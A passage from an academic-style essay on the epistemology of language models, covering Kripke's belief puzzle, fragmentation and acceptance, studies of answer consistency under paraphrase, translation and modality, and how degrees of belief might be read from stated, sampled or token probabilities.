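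Other philosophers individuate beliefs more coarsely. In *Inquiry* (1984), Robert Stalnaker treats the content of a belief as a set of possible worlds, meaning the complete ways things could be in which the belief is true. "London is pretty" and "Londres est jolie" are true in the same worlds, so they have the same content. Let L be the set of worlds in which London is pretty, and B the set of worlds that Pierre has not ruled out. Then:

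Pierre believes that London is pretty: B ⊆ L

Pierre believes that London is not pretty: B ⊆ not-L

Both hold only if B is empty. But the empty set is a subset of every set, so Pierre would then believe every proposition, including that London is in Spain. Coarse-grained content therefore cannot describe Pierre's beliefs if he has just one belief state.

One way out is to treat some of Pierre's beliefs as being about words. Perhaps he believes that the city called "Londres" is pretty and the city called "London" is not, which is consistent because the names could have belonged to different cities. Kripke accepts this description but thinks it doesn't answer the question of what Pierre believes about London. The other way out is to attribute more than one belief state to Pierre. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, quote Stalnaker's remark that a person's dispositions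 at one time may come from "several different belief states". Each state can be coherent even though the two contradict each other about London.

Salmon, in *A Note on Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*, accepts that Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that it is not, and holds that Pierre's ignorance excuses the contradiction. Salmon defines a normal speaker as one who takes each ordinary sentence to express the proposition it actually expresses, and sincere assent as assent that comes from believing that proposition. The one-way disquotation principle follows from these definitions by logic alone. The two-way version is false, because Pierre believes that London is pretty but will not say so in English. A Fregean will deny that the French sentence and its English translation express the same thing for Pierre, so the definitions do not end the dispute. Accepting Salmon's answer also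 means giving up the attractive idea that a careful thinker can always find the contradictions among her own beliefs.

### Information that is available for some purposes

Elga and Rayo develop the idea of separate states with cases that don't depend on names. Jack can say that he knows Beatrice Ogden as the person in apartment 23-H, but when someone asks him who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. We would expect him to answer both questions if he believed that Beatrice lives there and neither if he didn't, so Elga and Rayo instead list the information he can use in each situation. They call the list an access table and the situations elicitation conditions.

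Their method also covers outright conflict. A witness to a crime confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of line-ups, but confidently helps a police artist sketch a fat man with no beard. She isn't unsure, since she hesitates in neither task. Saying that she believes both things may be accurate, but it wouldn't distinguish her from a second witness who picked beardless men and had the artist draw bearded ones. An access table distinguishes them because it records which information goes with which task. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, each condition has its own set of credences, so the witness can be nearly certain in one condition that the man had a beard and nearly certain in the other that he didn't.

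Elga and Rayo's rule of thumb is that a person has a belief if her table predicts enough of the actions and reactions that people ordinarily associate with it. They reject the view that she believes whatever appears anywhere in her table. By this rule, Jack may have the belief about 23-H, but the witness is a poor candidate for either belief about the beard.

A table with enough rows could fit any behaviour without explaining it. Elga and Rayo therefore want conditions fine enough to capture what the person does and coarse enough to give a systematic account of it. They leave open which mental mechanisms are involved, and they think that ways of thinking, suitably spelled out, could serve the same purpose as their tables. The two accounts nearly coincide for Pierre, whose table has one row for questions about "Londres" and another for questions about "London". Schwarz, writing about people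 who overlook the consequences of what they know, finds fragmentation more promising than some rival models but still a crude simplification.

### Assent without belief

The remaining reply is that the disquotation principle fails. Engel (1998), in *Believing, Holding True, and Accepting*, reports that critics such as Ruth Barcan Marcus reject it because they do not think belief is a matter of assenting to sentences. Engel also describes someone who assents to a sentence without believing what it expresses. A reader who knows nothing about Chinese philosophy finds, in an expert's book, the statement that one cannot get a *shi* without having a *cheng*. She takes the sentence to be true on the expert's authority, but she does not believe what it expresses, because she doesn't understand it. Her case is not a counterexample to Kripke's version of the principle, which covers only normal users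 of the words. Pierre is a normal user, so anyone who rejects the principle in his case has to explain why it fails for him and works for his neighbours. Kripke offers no solution. He suspects that the ordinary practice of attributing beliefs may break down in such cases, and Salmon reads him as favouring the view that "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is neither true nor false.

People also act on propositions they do not believe. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, calls this attitude acceptance and distinguishes it from supposition and pretence. In one of his examples (quoted in full in Paglieri's *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*), a person planning a building project has only a range of possible costs from each contractor. To decide whether he can afford to do everything at once, he takes it for granted that each cost will be at the top of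 its range. If he were betting on the actual total, with the closest guess winning, he would reason differently. His belief about the likely cost is the same in both cases, but what he accepts depends on what he is deciding.

The main difference between acceptance and belief is that it can be reasonable to accept something in one practical context and not in another, but it is not normally reasonable to believe it in one and not in the other on the same evidence. Engel adds that people can choose what to accept but cannot believe things at will. A lawyer, for example, can accept in court that her client is innocent while thinking him guilty. Unlike belief, acceptance is all or nothing, and it depends on what is useful and need not follow the evidence.

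Paglieri doubts that acceptance is a separate attitude. The builder believes that the highest costs are unlikely but possible, and he badly wants to avoid running out of money. This belief and this goal are enough to explain his caution. That seems right about the builder, but it doesn't undermine Bratman's practical point that what people treat as settled in a plan can be a poor guide to what they think is true.

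### A model that is asked about gorse and furze

Gorse and furze are the same spiny shrub, and Kripke mentions that an English speaker could learn both words normally and still wonder whether they name one plant. Imagine a language model that always answers yes when asked whether gorse catches fire easily, and always answers no when asked the same about furze. A user asks both questions in one conversation, some way apart, so a change of instance cannot explain the conflict. Suppose also that both answers are assertions. The table shows what the model believes on each account.

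| Account | What the model believes | Further answers that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Ways of thinking | Two things, which do not conflict | It takes gorse and furze for different plants, and the split follows the names from task to task |
| Contradictory beliefs, as Salmon holds of Pierre | Two things, which contradict each other | The same |
| Coarse-grained content | Two contradictory things in separate belief states, or one thing about gorse and another about whatever "furze" names | The same |
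| Fragmentation | At most, partially, that gorse catches fire easily | It agrees that gorse is furze, but uses this fact in some tasks and not in others |
| Disquotation fails because the model does not understand "furze" | One thing, that gorse catches fire easily | It describes furze as some quite different plant |
| Acceptance | Possibly nothing about whether the plant burns | Its answers change with what is at stake while the evidence stays the same |

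A sensible first step is to ask the model what furze looks like. If it describes a fern, its "no" is like the answer of someone who has misunderstood "physician", and gives us no reason to think it believes that gorse is hard to burn. A vague description would be harder to interpret. Kripke allows that people can use "beech" and "elm" normally without being able to tell the trees apart, apparently because they share the words with a community that can. The dispute over whether a model's words mean anything is partly about whether it can rely on other speakers in this way.

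If the description is good, the user can ask whether gorse and furze are the same plant. If the model says no, and then withdraws one of its answers once told that they are, it was in Pierre's position and lacked a piece of information. The top three accounts in the table give the same predictions about what the model will say and do, so no further answer will decide among them. They differ in how they count propositions and belief states. Someone who only wants to predict the model can leave the counting open and note that the model's answers depend on which name is used.

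Suppose instead that the model says the two names refer to the same plant, but still gives conflicting answers when the questions come up separately. Missing information is no longer a good explanation, but fragmentation would be, particularly if the model's answers vary with the task. For example, the model might deny in a quiz that furze catches fire easily, but keep furze well away from the barn when it plans a farm. On Elga and Rayo's rule of thumb, whether it believes that the plant burns easily then depends on how many of the relevant tasks it handles as if that were true. A partial belief in this sense is different from a degree of belief near 0.5, which should make the model hedge under both names. If the model sees its two answers side by side, agrees that the plants are the same and stands by both answers, it is no longer like Pierre, and confusion becomes the more likely explanation.

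Acceptance calls for a different test. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) raise the possibility that language models accept propositions without believing them, and they think current methods of reading a model's internal states are too coarse to rule this out. They propose changing the practical stakes and the evidence and watching what the model treats as true. For example, the user might be compiling a crossword in one prompt and deciding what to plant beside a stable in another. If the model switches from "furze does not catch fire easily" to "furze catches fire easily" only because a mistake would now be more harmful, it is behaving like the builder. The prompts need careful wording, because mentioning a stable may itself hint that the plant is dangerous, and a model that took the hint would be responding to evidence rather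 than to the stakes. It would also help to ask the model for its best estimate of how quickly furze burns, just as the bet is used to get the builder's best estimate. A model that had merely accepted the cautious answer should give a less alarming figure.

Even a clear result would not show that the model has no beliefs. If Paglieri is right, accepting something for safety's sake involves believing other things, such as that furze might burn and that a fire would harm the horses.

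## Whether answers survive a change of wording, language or channel

The imaginary model in the gorse and furze example never varied its answers. Real models do, even when nobody changes the question, and any test of rewording has to allow for this. Suppose that a model answers a question correctly 80 per cent of the time and that its runs are independent. Two runs of the same prompt disagree if the first is right and the second wrong, or the other way round:

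0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 80 per cent of runs of the same prompt. In 32 per cent of pairs of runs, one answer will be right and the other wrong. If answers to two different wordings disagree at that same rate, there is no sign that the wording made a difference. Testing more wordings raises the chance of some disagreement, even if wording has no effect. In nine runs of one unchanged prompt, the chance of at least one right answer and one wrong one is 1 − 0.8⁹ − 0.2⁹, or about 87 per cent.

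A benchmark score alone doesn't show how often a model changes its answer when a question is repeated. A model could score 80 per cent while giving the same answers on every run. Researchers therefore have to rerun each question unchanged. They also have to decide how to treat refusals, because a model that refuses every time would look perfectly consistent. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), which puts each survey question to a model with ten random seeds, marks the noise in such cases as undefined instead of zero.

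### Rewording the question

Wording still matters with this control in place. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares pairs of answers to the same wording with pairs of answers to different wordings, all at a temperature of 0.7. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen-3 8B gave one right and one wrong answer in 6.6 per cent of pairs with the same wording and 17.2 per cent of pairs with different wordings. Different wordings produced more disagreement than repetition in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

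Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, ran a similar comparison on 25 models that graded or checked other text. Each model judged every item four times, twice under each of two instructions. In one pair, the first instruction asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the second whether it was "accurate". The researchers measured how much less often a model's answers agreed across the two wordings than when the same wording was repeated. The average drop across models was 5.7 percentage points for factual statements and 18.1 points for rating a summary's coherence from one to five. On factual statements, Claude Haiku always gave the same answer when the instruction was repeated, and did so 95.6 per cent of the time when it was reworded.

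The subtraction can mislead when a model often disagrees with itself on the same prompt. One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same coherence rating 63.0 per cent of the time when the prompt was repeated and 62.8 per cent of the time when it was reworded. The small difference doesn't show that the model is robust to rewording, because its ratings already varied so much when the wording stayed the same. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore disregard any result where a model's agreement with itself is below 90 per cent. They also discuss an objection from Hua and colleagues, who argue that much reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring, such as marking a correct answer wrong because of its format. This is less of a concern here because the judges had to choose from a few fixed labels.

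Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. Paraphrasing the questions usually changed average accuracy by less than five percentage points, but many results on individual questions changed in opposite directions and cancelled out. Their mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the result for the original wording differs from the most common result across all the wordings. It reached 23.3 per cent for the smallest model, Qwen-3 0.6B, on a set of competition mathematics problems. For GPT-4.1, the strongest model on the factual benchmarks, it ranged from 3.1 per cent on school mathematics to 13.9 per cent on SimpleQA, a benchmark of hard factual questions.

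Faghih and colleagues used deterministic decoding, equivalent to a temperature of zero, to limit sampling noise, and did not rerun unchanged prompts. This removes most of the noise, but in the tests in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, reruns under the same kind of decoding still differed in correctness in 0.2 to 4.9 per cent of cases. Noise on that scale could explain GPT-4.1's mismatches in school mathematics, but not mismatch rates of 14 or 23 per cent. Deterministic decoding also magnifies small effects. If a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.51 under one wording and 0.49 under another, with Sydney taking the rest, it will always answer "Canberra" to the first and "Sydney" to the second, although its degree of belief may have hardly changed.

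Many of the mismatches on factual questions also involve declining to answer, rather than a change between right and wrong. Faghih and colleagues sorted those answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. On SimpleQA, Qwen-3 1.7B had a mismatch rate of 21.8 per cent but got only 1.1 per cent of the original questions right, and 0.6 per cent by majority vote. At least 20 of those 21.8 points must therefore come from questions where the model switched between giving a wrong answer and declining to answer. These switches are changes in the model's willingness to guess and may involve no change in what it takes to be true.

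All of these tests assume that the different wordings mean the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes this a formal condition for separating the effect of wording from noise. Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini, one of the 13 models they tested, write the paraphrases and check that they kept the meaning. A second model then checked that each question and its paraphrase implied each other, and people reviewed about 1,250 of the pairs. On school mathematics, the reviewers disagreed with these automatic checks about 7.6 per cent of the time. With about eight paraphrases per question, independent errors at that rate would leave at least one altered question in nearly half of the sets. This matters for the study's strictest score, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every wording. GPT-4.1 scored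 70.0 per cent on this measure, compared with 94.0 per cent on the original wordings. When the researchers also required a stronger model, GPT-5, to approve each paraphrase, GPT-4.1's mismatch rate in school mathematics fell from 3.1 to 2.0 per cent.

Larger models were more consistent in these tests, and so were models that reasoned in writing first. Similarly, *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) reports that strong models of that year, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, gave nearly all "yes" or nearly all "no" answers to rephrased versions of a question, while Llama 3.1's answers were closer to an even split.

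### Neutral sentences and related facts

Researchers can also keep a question's wording fixed and change the text around it. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put a sentence before each question that was on the same topic but chosen not to help answer it. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they stated that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. They collected 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, and measured the distance between the two distributions. Their score, cross-contextual consistency, is one minus that distance, so a model whose answers stay the same scores close to 1.

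They then tested whether stable answers were more likely to be correct. The table gives the average AUROC across 16 models. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so random scores would give 0.5.

| Benchmark | Rerunning the same prompt | Paraphrasing | Adding a neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems (SVAMP) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
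| Long factual answers (FActScore) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| Short factual answers (SimpleQA) | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| High-school statistics (MMLU) | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |

The neutral sentences gave the best predictions of correctness on every benchmark, but rerunning the same prompt came within 0.08 each time. Much of what can be learned about correctness from stability can therefore be learned from the random variation between runs. Paraphrasing always did worse than rerunning, which Wu and colleagues attribute to paraphrases that shifted the meaning.

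None of these methods catches an error that a model repeats consistently. Wu and colleagues found clusters of such errors, particularly in statistics, where models gave the same wrong answer whatever came before the question. This limits the methods as tests of correctness but not as tests of belief, since a person with a firm false belief would also keep giving the same wrong answer.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, asked whether a model that knows one fact also knows the facts around it. For each of 2,000 facts they wrote about eight related questions, covering things that someone who understood the fact would be expected to know. The score multiplies the share of correct answers to the main question by the geometric mean of the shares for the related ones:

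Score = p(main) × [p(related 1) × … × p(related m)]^(1/m)

Suppose a model always gets the main question right and gets four related questions right 100, 90, 80 and 50 per cent of the time. The product of those four rates is 0.36, and the score is its fourth root, about 0.77.

This score predicts whether an answer survives misleading context. In one condition, other AI agents discussed the question first and gave a wrong answer or talked about a plausible rival. Xu and colleagues tested the score only on questions that the models already answered correctly in all 30 runs, so their results don't show whether it predicts correctness. The table compares the facts in the top 35 per cent by score with those in the bottom 35 per cent.

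| Model | Fall in accuracy, high-scoring facts | Fall in accuracy, low-scoring facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 16.0 points | 25.7 points |
| Qwen3 30B | 17.6 points | 28.8 points |
| Qwen3 30B with reasoning | 11.3 points | 22.6 points |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7 points | 28.3 points |

In a pilot study on 995 questions that Qwen3 had answered correctly 30 times out of 30, misleading context cut its accuracy to 33.8 per cent. Xu and colleagues conclude that a belief can be brittle even when the model's answers are perfectly consistent. Even a person who is sure that Marcelo Viana was a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012 might reasonably change their answer if several colleagues all named Jacob Palis. Unlike a neutral sentence, the colleagues' testimony is evidence, so a change of answer in response to it shows how easily others can talk the model out of a belief,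 not that it lacked one.

### Changing the language

A test of rewording needs a control in which the same prompt is rerun, and a test of any larger change needs a control in which the prompt is only reworded. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 changed its answers to 14.9 per cent of 919 medical questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and to 14.1 per cent when they merely paraphrased a sentence. The first figure alone is therefore not good evidence that the model is sensitive to gender. Translation replaces nearly every word, so some of the difference between a model's English and French answers may come from the rewording rather than the language itself.

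Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) included this control in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They gave five models the official English, Spanish and French versions of the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on an economic and a social axis. They presented each statement separately, four times. On the economic axis, where lower scores are further left, GPT-3.5 scored −5.651 in English, −3.526 in Spanish (2.125 points further right) and −0.870 in French.

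The researchers repeated the test with new machine translations of the English questionnaire. They then reworded all three versions by machine-translating them into German and back. The table shows some of the economic shifts. A positive number means the model scored further right than it did in English.

| Model and language | Official versions | Fresh translation | All versions reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
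| GPT-3.5, Spanish | 2.125 | 2.656 | −0.031 |
| GPT-3.5, French | 4.781 | 5.625 | 2.594 |
| GPT-5.2, French | −1.719 | −1.625 | −3.062 |
| Qwen-2.5, Spanish | 0.000 | 0.594 | −1.469 |
| Mistral Large, Spanish | −1.719 | −1.188 | −1.562 |

GPT-3.5 scored further right in Spanish than in English, by about twice its standard deviation across runs. The difference remained with a new translation but disappeared when the wording changed. The English questionnaire had also been reworded, so the change in either language could be the cause. Rewording the English version moved four models' economic scores to the right by 0.9 to 2.5 points, although those runs took place in separate sessions and other things may have differed. Since a change of phrasing in one language can move a score as far as switching to Spanish did, the results from the official versions alone don't show that GPT-3.5 held more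 right-wing views in Spanish.

Rewording did not remove all the differences. GPT-3.5's French shift shrank but remained large, and Qwen-2.5 acquired a Spanish shift. On a second political questionnaire, scores again differed between languages, but not always for the same models or in the same direction. Levy Yeyati and colleagues conclude only that the score depends on the language and the questionnaire as well as the model, not that a model holds different political beliefs in different languages. They also cite a study by Weeber and colleagues that found very few significant differences across five Western European languages. That study covered only the six of 15 models that had passed an earlier robustness test, so it may have left out the models most likely to vary.

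Models also answer factual questions inconsistently across languages, even though translation is less likely to change the meaning of these questions. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) samples answers to the same factual questions many times in English, German, Spanish, Bulgarian, Swedish and Korean. The distribution of answers often shifts sharply with the language. These shifts are between whole distributions, so one unusual answer cannot explain them.

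A model might lack the fact in one of the languages, but *PolyFact* (2026) cites studies of models' internal workings that point to two other possibilities. The model may fail to connect the question to a representation that its languages share, or it may reach that representation but fail to turn it into the right word. In the second case, a model that answers "Sydney" in French would have found the right city internally and gone wrong only when putting it into French.

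*On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) reports that models were more consistent about a fact when they mapped the people, places or things in it to the same internal concepts across languages. Adding the subject's English name to a question in another language made the answers more accurate and more consistent. This resembles telling Kripke's Pierre that Londres is London, except that Pierre thought the names referred to different cities, while the model may have had no view about whether its two names referred to different things. The English name doesn't contain the answer, so the model must already have had the information in some form. But the improvement doesn't show that the model used that information to answer the original question.

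### From text to images and speech

A model that accepts images can be asked the same question as typed text or as an image of that text. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models questions in both forms and in a mixture of the two. No model reasoned consistently across the three forms, even when the researchers controlled for errors in reading the images. The colour and resolution of the text made a difference even when a model had recognised the words correctly, but the font did not.

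The researchers also found that answers were more consistent where the internal representations of the text and the image were more alike. They suggest that a model reasons differently about the two because it represents them in different places. *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (2026) criticises comparisons of this kind for treating a representation as a whole. An image of a question also carries information about colour and layout, so two representations could differ in those respects and still match in the part that produces the answer, or the reverse.

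The same paper cites inconsistency in omni models, which accept sound as well as text and images. A fair test with speech would need a version of the reading check to confirm that the model recognized the words correctly. Code needs a different check, since a model that cannot complete a function that returns a given country's capital may just be bad at programming.

### Uneven retrieval or no single belief

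One reading of these results, shared by Faghih and colleagues, is that the model has the belief but does not always retrieve it. They count a model as knowing a fact if it answers correctly in at least one wording, because they consider a lucky guess very unlikely. For example, a model that knew only that the capital of France was a city would have thousands of cities to choose from.

This argument shows that the model has some relevant information, but not that it has the belief. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" 20 per cent of the time and "Sydney" the other 80, whatever the wording. If it is asked once in each of nine wordings and the answers are independent, it has an 87 per cent chance of answering "Canberra" at least once, though "Sydney" would better describe what it believes. By the same argument, one "Sydney" in nine answers would be equally good evidence of a hidden belief in Sydney,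 because a random guess among thousands of cities is no more likely to produce "Sydney" than "Canberra".

Faghih and colleagues also tried to recover the hidden knowledge by having models paraphrase each question before answering. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1's correct answers rose from 39.4 to 41.8 per cent with hardly any more wrong ones, which is modest evidence that the model retrieves its knowledge unevenly. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 per cent, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 per cent. It declined far less often, so the method mostly produced more guesses.

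Alternatively, there may be no single belief to retrieve. Wu and colleagues describe a model as a mixture of views, each of which labels a set of basic claims true or false and has some probability of determining the answer. Different contexts bring out different views. On this account, a model with a 70 per cent chance of answering "Canberra" and a 30 per cent chance of answering "Sydney" need not have one opinion that it sometimes fails to express, though a particular instance might still have its own.

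An early finding seemed to favour this second reading. In 2023 Berglund and colleagues reported the "reversal curse", in which models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" failed to learn that B is A. A model might correctly name a film star's mother but be unable to name her famous child. This suggested that training had stored a one-way link between phrases rather than a proposition that both sentences express. The same study found that models could reverse a fact given in the prompt, so the problem lay in what they had learned rather than in their logic. Newer models have long since replaced the ones tested. Wu and colleagues still cite the result as an example of inconsistency, but they did not test whether it holds for the models in their own study.

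Repeated sampling can distinguish the two readings from each other and from simple uncertainty. The table shows three invented patterns, each with 100 runs per question.

| Plain English question | Reworded English question | French question | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 Canberra, 40 Sydney | 58 Canberra, 42 Sydney | 61 Canberra, 39 Sydney | One uncertain view, which the wording does not affect |
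| 98 Canberra, 2 Sydney | 95 Canberra, 5 "I don't know" | 45 Canberra, 40 "I don't know", 15 various other cities | One belief, unevenly retrieved |
| 98 Canberra, 2 Sydney | 97 Canberra, 3 Sydney | 4 Canberra, 96 Sydney | No single belief across the two languages |

Hints and follow-up questions would strengthen the diagnosis. If the model is failing to retrieve the answer in French, a hint that does not contain the answer, such as the country's English name, should move its French answers towards Canberra, but the country's French name in the English question should not move its English answers towards Sydney. If the model has different answers for different contexts, hints should work about equally well in both directions. The related questions that Xu and colleagues used would also help. If the model answers "Sydney" in French and also says in French that the federal parliament is there,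 its French answers fit together, which looks more like a fragmented mind than a slip. If it says the parliament is in Canberra, failed retrieval is more likely.

For factual questions, existing results tend to favour uneven retrieval as the explanation for inconsistent answers. Using English names improves answers in other languages, and models misled by their context often corrected themselves when Xu and colleagues asked them to reconsider. For Qwen3, this request cut the loss of accuracy on low-scoring facts from 28.8 to 16.0 points. But a request to reconsider can also signal that the first answer was wrong. A stricter test would make the same request after correct answers and count how many the model abandoned.

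Political opinions give less support to a single belief behind the answers. They don't clearly support a separate belief for each language either, since a settled Spanish opinion should survive a rewording in Spanish. GPT-3.5's French answers come closest to showing a separate belief, because their rightward shift persisted through both the new translation and the rewording, though with the rewording it was little more than half its original size.

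## Reading a degree of belief from stated confidence, repeated answers or token probabilities

A model that names Canberra as Australia's capital 60 times in 100 and Sydney the other 40 seems unsure. But its degree of belief in Canberra is 0.6 only if the frequency of an answer matches the model's confidence in it. Researchers make a similar assumption when they ask a model to state a probability, or when they use the probabilities it assigns to tokens. Keeling and Street argue that nobody has yet justified any of these assumptions. They think that even if models have degrees of belief, the figures researchers attribute to them could be generally wrong.

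### Asking for a number

When a researcher asks a model how likely a proposition is to be true, the software samples the number in the reply from a probability distribution, as it does any other text. Keeling and Street therefore object to reading the model's degree of belief directly from the reply. A model that replies "95%" might have replied "80%" on another run, and it can't have both degrees of belief at once. One answer is to ask many times and see where the replies cluster. If nearly all of 100 replies lie between 93 and 97 per cent, 95 is a sensible estimate. A person who is about 95 per cent sure might also say 93 on one occasion and 96 on another.

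Asking a model the same question repeatedly averages out random variation in its answers, but doesn't correct a consistent tendency to misreport, such as imitating the figure a person would give in the same context. For a similar reason, Keeling and Street don't treat models' self-reports as evidence that models have any degrees of belief, though they allow that such reports might count as evidence under the right conditions.

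### Counting answers

A researcher who counts repeated answers must first group those that mean the same thing. The size of each group depends on the sampling temperature as well as on the model. Suppose "Canberra" has a probability of 0.8 at a temperature of 1, and the only other answer, "Sydney", has 0.2. The odds are 4 to 1 at that temperature, and 4^(1/T) to 1 at a temperature of T.

| Temperature | Odds on "Canberra" | Probability of "Canberra" |
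|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 0.67 |

The network's weights are the same in every row. If the model has a degree of belief, it presumably comes from those weights, so a user shouldn't be able to raise it from 0.80 to 0.94 by changing a setting. Another setting, top-p, has a similar effect. It restricts sampling to the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, "Canberra" alone exceeds it, so the model gives that answer every time.

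Keeling and Street think that researchers can avoid these distortions by using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and a top-p of 1, which excludes no tokens. But they still find no mechanism that would make the frequency of an answer track the model's confidence in it. A person who is 80 per cent sure that the capital of Australia is Canberra says "Canberra" every time she is asked, rather than "Sydney" one time in five, because "Canberra" is her best answer. If training led a model to do the same, counting its answers would overstate its confidence.

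### Adding up tokens

Token probabilities can be read directly, without a lottery. But they are probabilities of strings, whereas a degree of belief is in a proposition, and many strings can affirm the same proposition. Suppose we ask a model "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.50, "Sure" 0.12, "Absolutely" 0.08, "No" 0.10, "Probably" 0.12, and irrelevant tokens the remaining 0.08. Keeling and Street consider three rules for turning these probabilities into a degree of belief, and each gives a different result.

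| Rule | Calculation | Degree of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Take the probability of "Yes" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Add up all the affirmative tokens | 0.50 + 0.12 + 0.08 | 0.70 |
| Divide the affirmative total by the affirmative and negative totals combined | 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.10) | 0.88 |

The first rule ignores "Sure" and "Absolutely", which affirm the proposition just as "Yes" does. Under the second, the model's degree of belief that Canberra is not the capital would be 0.10, so its degrees of belief in the proposition and its negation would add up to only 0.80. The third makes them add up to 1 by discarding every other token. That is reasonable for irrelevant tokens, but "Probably" also expresses an attitude to the proposition. It is hard to say how much "Probably" should count, because the word conveys a level of confidence and the model also gives the word a probability. Even a rule that solved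 this problem would give different results for "Is Canberra the capital?" and "Is it true that Canberra is the capital?", because token probabilities change with the wording.

Restricting a model to one-word answers, an obvious remedy, can change what it chooses. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had a late-2024 version of GPT-4o choose Pampers diapers, Huggies diapers or neither. Huggies always cost 30 cents per diaper, while the price of Pampers ranged from 25 to 40 cents in one-cent steps. They ran each price 1,000 times at a temperature of 1. The model's choices responded more sharply to price when it had to answer in one word than when it could answer freely.

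The free answers also show how widely a model can spread one choice over different strings. GPT-4o chose Pampers in 68 per cent of all runs, but the most common opening that led to Pampers, "I would choose" followed by the brand in bold, accounted for only 37 per cent. Sun and Zhang deal with this by finding the first token that settles the choice, which they call the pivot token. They read the probabilities of the alternatives at that point and rescale them to sum to one. The position varies from run to run, so they average the results:

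Average probability at the pivot = long-run frequency of the choice

This holds at a temperature of 1 with no tokens excluded. After any given opening, the rescaled probability of "Pampers" at the pivot is the chance that the model goes on to choose Pampers, so averaging over openings gives the overall chance. Using pivot probabilities is faster than counting choices. To estimate the effect of price to within 10 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, the researchers needed 5 runs per price instead of 93.

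Sun and Zhang call the pivot probability "model belief" but take no position on whether models really have beliefs, and their proof doesn't depend on the answer. Counting repeated answers and reading token probabilities give the same result in the long run because the software draws answers from those probabilities, so their agreement isn't independent evidence of a degree of belief. The proof also explains why one run can mislead when a model reasons in writing. If the reasoning in that run leads to Canberra, the final token may have a probability close to 1, even if other runs would have led to Sydney.

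### Stated and actual choices

Sun and Zhang then asked GPT-4o to state its chances of buying each brand, as percentages adding up to 100. Its actual choices depended heavily on price. It almost always chose Pampers when they cost less than Huggies, and about half the time when they cost 34 cents. But its stated probability of choosing Pampers stayed between 0.42 and 0.49 at every price. Even at 25 cents, it put its chance of buying Pampers at less than half, although it chose them nearly every time.

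People also struggle to say exactly how strong their preferences are, and Sun and Zhang suggest that models may be unable to state their choice probabilities for a similar reason. Alternatively, the second prompt may have encouraged the model to spread its percentages by telling it not to just pick one brand. In either case, the model was predicting its own purchases, and it could do that badly but still accurately report its confidence that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The result does show that researchers can't assume that stated and counted probabilities measure the same thing. In medical decisions, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) found that models' actions revealed relevant information missing from their stated probabilities, though the discrepancy was fairly small for the strongest models.

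### Whether the probabilities fit together

Researchers can check whether the figures from one method are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability, even though nobody can look up a model's true degree of belief to see which method is right. One such rule is that the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to 1. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, and will therefore pay 70 cents for a bet on the claim and 60 cents for a bet on its negation, each returning $1 if it wins. Buying both bets costs $1.30, and exactly one pays out, so the forecaster is sure to lose 30 cents.

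Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, applied this test to 480 pairs of questions about short texts. Each text had three possible labels, for example that one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. For each label, one question asked whether it was correct and the other whether it was not. They compared Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. They took Qwen's probabilities both from the figures it stated and from its first tokens. For the tokens, they used a version of the third rule above, dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

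| Model and method | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average sum |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, token probabilities | 0.293 | 0.736 |
| Qwen, stated probabilities | 0.122 | 1.054 |
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.054 |

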